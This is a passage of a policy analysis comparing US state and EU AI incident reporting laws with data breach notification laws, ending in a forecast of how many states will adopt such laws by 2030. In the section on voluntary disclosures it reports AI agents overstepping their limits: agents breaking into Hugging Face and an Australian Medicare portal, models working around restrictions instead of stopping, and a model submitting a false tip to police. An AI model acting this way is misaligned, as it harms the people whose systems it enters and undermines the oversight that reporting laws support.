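Variety among the states had the important benefit of letting researchers study firms' breach letters. New Hampshire, Maryland and Vermont were publishing letters by 2010, California joined them in 2012, and nine states were doing so by 2017. These states supplied the letters that Bisogni coded, and the states that didn't publish provided a comparison.

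Bisogni thinks a federal law could set the content of notices and require them to be published in one place. Kesari argues instead that a federal law would achieve little if it copied the provisions state laws already share, and that it should leave states free to go further. The two ideas are compatible if the federal rules are a minimum. If every state adopted the same AI reporting law, researchers would lose the variety that made these comparisons possible, though New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines leave some of it.

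### What the public will see of AI reports

California's AI incident law resembles the weakest arrangement in the breach studies, in which an official receives notices but doesn't publish them. As of early December 2026, the state had not published how many reports it had received. The public knows of one event that California decided was not reportable, the Hugging Face intrusion.

The first official information will be Cal OES's anonymised summary, due on 1 January 2027. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The law does not require the summary to give the number of reports, how long developers took to file them or how many arrived late.

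California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any law that limits public access to government records. In SB 53, the legislature justified keeping incident reports secret by saying they may contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response if it became public. That is a good reason to withhold a description of an unfixed flaw, but a much weaker one once the developer has fixed it. Bisogni and colleagues recommended that European data protection authorities publish breach notices after a grace period, and the same approach could work for AI reports. Cal OES could withhold technical details for longer and still publish the type of incident and the dates.

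SB 53 requires reports to include the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, although the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. An official who receives a report 60 days after an incident may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer took 50 days to notice and legally reported ten days later, or noticed at once and missed the deadline. Cal OES could solve this by asking for the discovery date on its form.

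Keeping breach notices confidential might encourage companies to report. Under European data protection law, organisations must report most breaches of personal data to a national authority within 72 hours, and the authorities generally don't publish the notices. The Netherlands received 20,881 reports in 2018, while the ITRC listed 1,244 breaches in the United States. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the American list contains only breaches that became public. But Bisogni and Asghari suggest that European companies report too much as a precaution, since a confidential notice does little damage to their reputation and the fines for not reporting are large.

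California's AI law offers developers similar confidentiality but lacks the other conditions that produced those numbers. It covers a narrow set of incidents and its maximum fine is $1 million, so a company unsure whether an event qualifies has less reason to report it.

### The European duty to report

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it covers models that fall outside the state laws.

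The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" allows. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply, fills that gap:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
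| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the code, a company also sends updates until it has resolved the incident, and then a final report. These reports should cover the chain of events, the likely root cause and what the company is doing about it. This is much closer than California's short description to what Wei and Heim want from a system for learning from accidents. The difference seems to matter, because companies left causes and dates out of their breach letters when nobody required them.

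Longer reports are useful only if companies file them, and there are reasons to expect they won't. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm, and a company that supplies a model to thousands of other businesses often won't hear about the harm, or can argue that one of those businesses caused it. The same article also requires the company to assess and reduce its models' risks, and a reported incident may be evidence that it failed to do so. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines that large make it riskier not to report, but they also give companies a strong reason to interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

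### What companies disclosed voluntarily in 2026

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents in 2026 came from outside these legal duties. Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. On 9 October Anthropic (2026) published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

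In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Those two months combine the delays that Bisogni measured separately, from event to discovery and from discovery to notice. If Anthropic took most of that time to notice the tip, a reporting deadline would have made little difference, and the company needed better monitoring of its agents. If it noticed quickly and then investigated for weeks, the police would have heard much sooner under a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days.

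The delay was not unusual for breach notices, which in 2014 reached customers a median of 58 days after the breach. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports a longer delay, in which an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and the government did not learn of it until September. But AI developers should be faster to give notice than the companies in Bisogni's sample, because they run the agent themselves and can usually keep a full record of what it did, whereas a shop has to discover an intruder who is trying to hide.

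California's law would not have required a report of the false tip. Nobody was hurt, and Haiku, as Anthropic's small model, probably falls below the computing threshold too. Voluntary disclosure therefore covered events that the law does not, and it gave the public details that a confidential report would not have.

It also left the companies in control of what they described and how. Anthropic called the impact of its cases minimal, which may be right, but outsiders must rely mostly on its own account. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more cases than one that doesn't, so OpenAI's 19 cases don't show that its agents misbehave more than those of a company that published none. Breach researchers had the same problem with their counts and made progress by comparing states with different rules, but so few companies build frontier models that there is little to compare. Officials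 would learn more by requiring every developer to search for the same events and state how it searched.

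## Where the comparison fails and what it still predicts

The breach record is an imperfect guide to the spread of AI incident reporting laws because states gain less from passing these laws than they did from passing breach laws. The AI laws also cover far fewer companies, depend on events that are harder to recognise, and face opposition from the White House. These differences should make them spread less widely than breach laws did, though states still have reasons to pass their own.

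### What one more law adds

Ohio's breach notification law gave Ohioans a right to breach notices that they did not have before. If Ohio copied California's AI law, however, it would mostly receive incident reports that three other states already had.

Ohio could not read those other reports, though, because SB 53 gives other states no right to see them. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict what officials can share from developers' assessments of their internal AI use. They warn that such information is less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Ohio's attorney general would also need an Ohio law to fine a developer for hiding an incident. With a 24-hour deadline, Ohio would receive a report up to two weeks before California's was due.

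A reporting office doesn't have to cost taxpayers much, either. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes a fee that makes each large developer pay its share of the state's costs.

These reasons matter most in a state whose officials could act on a report. Few states employ people who can judge whether a model's behaviour was dangerous. A state that only wanted copies of reports could get them more easily through a sharing agreement, if California changed its law to allow one. So fewer states are likely to pass AI reporting laws than passed breach laws, and those that do will probably add requirements of their own, as New York did with its 72-hour deadline and Illinois with its audits.

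### A handful of companies

Breach laws apply to most employers in a state, so legislators hear from local hospitals, shops and universities about breach bills. California's and New York's AI laws apply to only "a handful" of developers, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), and most of those developers are based in California. A legislature in Nebraska would face little local opposition to such a law, but few Nebraskans would ask for one.

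Some developers now support these laws. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the Illinois one, calling the approach a kind of "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set a standard for the whole market (Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026)). That support makes a bill easier to pass but weakens the case for further bills, because a fourth law changes little if three states can set the national standard. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, worries that rules written for the largest developers will still affect the smaller companies that build on their models.

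The first definitions of an AI incident should also be easier to amend than the first breach definitions were, because only a few legal departments would have to rewrite their procedures. California's $250,000 threshold for replacing breach letters with cheaper notice has lasted since 2002 partly because thousands of organisations and many other statutes rely on it. However, a state that amends its AI law alone would make its requirements differ from those of other states.

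### Recognising an incident

A company can usually tell whether a stolen file contained Social Security numbers, but it is much harder to tell whether a model deceived its developer or got out of control. European legislators, who wrote their definition of a "serious incident" separately, had the same trouble. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, because the relevant clause covers harm to "property", which appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission has acknowledged that the definition fits AI systems better than frontier models. An incident's end date can also be unclear. Sidhu and colleagues note that existing reporting forms don't specify whether an incident ends when the developer fixes the system or when the harm stops.

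Breach laws had hard cases too, such as deciding whether a thief was likely to misuse the data, and companies learned to handle them. Arnold and Llerena suggest making the AI cases easier by having developers file a simple notice first and a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. Developers would then not have to prove deception before filing the first notice. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

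They would also base the duty on events likely to change what governments understand about AI risks, including unexpected ones. This is broader than the current definition, but a developer could still leave out an event by saying it was expected.

Unclear definitions could slow the spread of the laws by keeping the number of reports low. A legislator in another state can't tell from a summary of two incidents whether the law is working. More than a year after the governor signed SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed how to sort and prioritise incident information among the choices California had to make.

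### Washington's interest in frontier AI

In 2005, 22 states passed breach notification laws while Congress debated its own bills, and the debate did not visibly slow the states. The federal government treats frontier AI as a security matter, however, and has intervened directly. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it viewed the proposal as "an unfixable bill", and the bill died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

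Arnold and Llerena, who want more reporting, accept that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. That is a serious argument for leaving AI incident reporting to the federal government, but there is still no general federal law requiring reports. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker made that point when he signed his state's act, blaming special interests for Congress's failure to pass similar legislation, Maggie Dougherty of Capitol News Illinois reported. A state also has its own interest in an AI attack on a hospital or water utility, whether or not the attack affects national security.

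The White House's opposition has not settled the matter for Republicans. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, although voters may have had other reasons for choosing him. That month, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act. Defending the power to pass such laws is much easier than passing one, but the letter shows that opposition to preemption extends well beyond California and New York.

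The most likely effect is a partisan split. Six states under full Republican control passed breach laws in 2005, while all three AI laws came from states under full Democratic control. If the White House keeps persuading Republican legislatures to drop these bills, the AI laws could stop spreading at around half the states, even if every Democratic legislature wanted one.

### Two clocks

One way to compare the spread of AI laws with that of breach laws is to count from the first law of each kind. California's governor signed the breach law on 25 September 2002 and SB 53 on 29 September 2025, almost exactly 23 years later. The end of 2026 therefore matches the end of 2003 in the breach record, and the end of 2030 matches the end of 2007.

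The other starting point is the event that prompted other states to act. For breach laws that was ChoicePoint's announcement on 16 February 2005, and for AI laws the best candidate is OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By 1 July 2005, 135 days after ChoicePoint's announcement, 19 states had breach laws. On 3 December 2026, 135 days after OpenAI's admission, three states had AI laws, all passed before it.

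Much of that gap comes from the legislative calendar. ChoicePoint made its announcement while most legislatures were meeting, but by late July most have finished for the year. A fairer comparison matches the first full round of sessions after each event, which pairs 2027 with 2005 and each later year with the one 22 years before it. Every state legislature has a regular session in 2027, as in 2005, including the few that meet only in odd years.

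| End of year | States with an AI reporting law | States with a breach law, counting from the first law | States with a breach law, counting sessions from the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 1 (2003) | 1 (2004) |
| 2027 | | 1 (2004) | 23 (2005) |
| 2028 | | 23 (2005) | 34 (2006) |
| 2029 | | 34 (2006) | 38 (2007) |
| 2030 | | 38 (2007) | 44 (2008) |

The AI laws are ahead on both clocks so far. The clocks differ most for 2027, when one predicts no new laws and the other predicts 20. Neither is a safe forecast, partly because the Hugging Face intrusion differed from the ChoicePoint breach. ChoicePoint showed that California's law worked and that people in other states were missing out. The Hugging Face intrusion left it unclear what California's AI law covers, and state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report it. Legislators might respond by writing a better definition,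 which takes longer than copying one. If a worse incident later harms residents of many states, the second clock should start from that event instead.

### A range for 2030

The range below is an original calculation, not a published forecast. It counts states that have enacted a duty on frontier developers to report incidents by the end of 2030, after four more years of legislative sessions. The formula is:

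states in 2030 = 3 + K × (1 − (1 − h)⁴)

K is the number of other states that might realistically pass such a law, and h is the share of the remaining states in that group that pass one each year. Setting K below 47 allows for states that will never adopt. Mallinson and Jansa describe cure models, which do the same more formally. This matters for policies like lotteries, which only 44 states had by 2013, almost fifty years after the first.

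The main estimate sets K at 14. Seven of these are the states among the ten most populous without an AI reporting law: Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Georgia, North Carolina and Michigan. The other seven are Connecticut, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont and Virginia. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists bills on frontier or similar general-purpose models in these seven states and Michigan as of March 2026. Connecticut has since enacted its bill, SB 5. Engine says SB 5 regulates frontier developers but still counts Illinois as the third state with a law on catastrophic AI risks. If SB 5 imposes a comparable reporting duty, the current count should be four.

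The share of remaining states that act each year, h, could be any of three rates. For breach laws, it was 41 percent from 2005 to 2008 and 16 percent after that. For AI, it is 9.4 percent so far, because three of these 17 large or interested states have acted in 32 state-years (17 in 2025 and 15 in 2026). If h is 16 percent, the share of states that still haven't acted after four years would be (1 − 0.16)⁴, or 0.498, so about seven of the 14 remaining states would act and the total would be ten.

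| Assumption | New laws in 2027 | States by end of 2030 | What would show it to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 47 states may adopt, 41% a year | 19 | 44 | Small states and Republican legislatures pass laws in the first half of 2027 |
| All 47 may adopt, 16% a year | 8 | 27 | Several states outside the list of 14 act by 2028 |
| 14 may adopt, 41% a year | 6 | 15 | Most large states act by 2029 and few small ones follow |
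| 14 may adopt, 16% a year | 2 | 10 | About two states a year act, mostly large ones or those with earlier bills |
| 14 may adopt, 9.4% a year | 1 | 8 | One state a year acts, while most bills die in committee |
| 14 may adopt, 16% a year, until Congress blocks state laws at the end of 2027 | 2 | 5 | Congress passes a ceiling with no exception for stronger state laws |

Without a federal ceiling, the most plausible range is eight to fifteen states, and ten is the best single guess. Even if K and h were right, chance alone could shift the count by about two states in either direction. State lotteries reached 27 states in their first 22 years, or about 1.2 a year, and a similar pace would bring the AI laws to eight states by the end of 2030.

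The list of 14 is the weakest part of the calculation. It leaves out Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, which may be more ready to act than Georgia, and it includes Utah, where a bill has already failed. A law in Maryland would not disprove the forecast, but laws in several states not on the list would mean K was too low.

The forecast could also be far too low, as a 2004 forecast of breach laws would have been, because a single scandal could lead many states to pass mandates at once, especially if it hurt people and officials had kept an earlier warning secret. The chance that more than fifteen states will have mandates by 2030 is perhaps one in five. But first laws sometimes fail to spread. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, delayed it, and, after a federal lawsuit that the Justice Department joined, replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026 before the original took effect. Legislators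 elsewhere turned mostly to narrower bills.

A federal law's effect on the count would depend on its terms. The last row of the table assumes a ceiling like the FRONTIER Act's, which would leave about five state laws, probably with none of their reporting duties enforceable. Such a ceiling looks less likely than it did in July. Broadband Breakfast reports that the approach in a summary Representative Lori Trahan published on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. A federal minimum under which states received the reports would leave them free to pass their own laws but remove one of the main reasons to do so, and would probably keep the total near eight.

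One early test will be whether Fiefia, who moves to the Utah Senate in January, brings back his bill. If Utah passed it over the White House's objections, other Republican states would have an example to follow.

### Reporting on ordinary AI products

AI reporting duties could spread faster through laws on products that people use every day. The clearest model is California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their procedures. The office must publish the data. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

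This law resembles a breach law more closely than SB 53 does. It protects residents and applies to many operators, some of them small. Parents in any state can understand the danger, and another state's law helps them only if a company voluntarily extends the protection. Chatbot bills have spread accordingly. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (October 2025) found that 3.8 percent of the AI bills it classified were about chatbots and 2.9 percent were about frontier and foundation models. According to Engine, legislators in 34 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in the 2026 sessions, and at least a dozen became law. Only one state passed a frontier reporting law that year.

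Most of those chatbot laws require warnings, age checks or safeguards, so they would not count as reporting mandates. But a legislature that already regulates chatbots can amend its law to require incident reports, much as states amended their breach laws to require notice to regulators.

Simple counts could also mislead. Suppose one service has ten million users and makes 5,000 crisis referrals, while another has one million users and makes 1,000. The first makes five times as many referrals, but the second makes twice as many per 1,000 users (1 compared with 0.5). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends estimating exposure and harm separately because a high raw count can reflect a system's popularity rather than its danger. Even a higher rate could reflect better detection instead of greater danger. SB 243 requires services to report the number of referrals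 but not the number of users, so officials would need to ask for it.

Researchers have also called for incident reporting on AI agents that the frontier laws don't cover. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a post introducing their memo on New York's law, that the duty to report should depend on how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate, rather than on the amount of computing used to train it. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Because the developer of such a model often cannot see what happens after someone downloads it, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that build, adapt and use a system.

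Requiring organisations that use AI agents to report incidents would close the largest gap in the state laws. It would also give states a stronger reason to act, because the hospital or bank using an agent is local even when its developer is not. But it would bring in the problems of the breach laws. Thousands of organisations would need to recognise reportable events, small businesses would ask for exemptions, and officials would receive many reports of uneven quality. Legislators would first have to decide which agent failures matter. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards yet exist for describing or analysing AI incidents, so a state that acted soon would have to write its own.

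### Borrowed channels

A government can also add AI incident reporting to a regime it already runs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* surveys this approach across the European Union and nineteen countries that, like most American states, host no frontier developer. Ten of the twenty have no AI incident reporting duty of their own. The survey found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, but only three state both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions places a binding duty on companies that build models to report serious incidents.

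Existing duties in other countries mostly fall on local organisations that use AI or carry its output. This supports the idea that states without frontier developers will regulate the AI use they can see before they regulate distant companies. The comparison is loose, because an American state can rely on Congress or other states in ways a country cannot.

Eight of the 27 provisions use channels built for financial crime, cyber attacks, data breaches or online safety. Seven of the eight are in guidance instead of binding law. South Korea has a national AI statute, but its only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which would report through the existing system for financial incidents. Even a serious AI failure outside finance would not reach that channel.

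An existing reporting system that is used for AI incidents keeps its original reporting criteria unless somebody changes them, as Israel and India have. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India added AI-assisted hacking to the events that organisations must report to its national cyber agency within six hours. These small changes let officials find the AI cases among the others.

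American states could do something similar with their breach laws. Suppose an AI agent copies a hospital's patient records. In states whose laws cover health data, the hospital would probably have to notify the patients, as it would if a human hacker had stolen the records, though lawyers might argue over whether an agent counts as an "unauthorised person". If the agent altered or deleted the records without copying or viewing them, most breach laws would not apply. A short amendment could cover that event and require the hospital to disclose that an AI agent was involved. All fifty states already have a breach law to amend, and most require notice to a state official.

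Such an amendment would apply to the victim but not to the agent's developer, who knows how the agent behaved and whether it has done the same thing elsewhere. Every duty in the survey has this limit, because each requires one organisation to report on what it controls. None creates a body to combine the reports and find the same failure in several models or places. The Identity Theft Resource Center filled that gap for breaches with its national list, but some states published their breach notices, whereas California keeps individual AI reports confidential.
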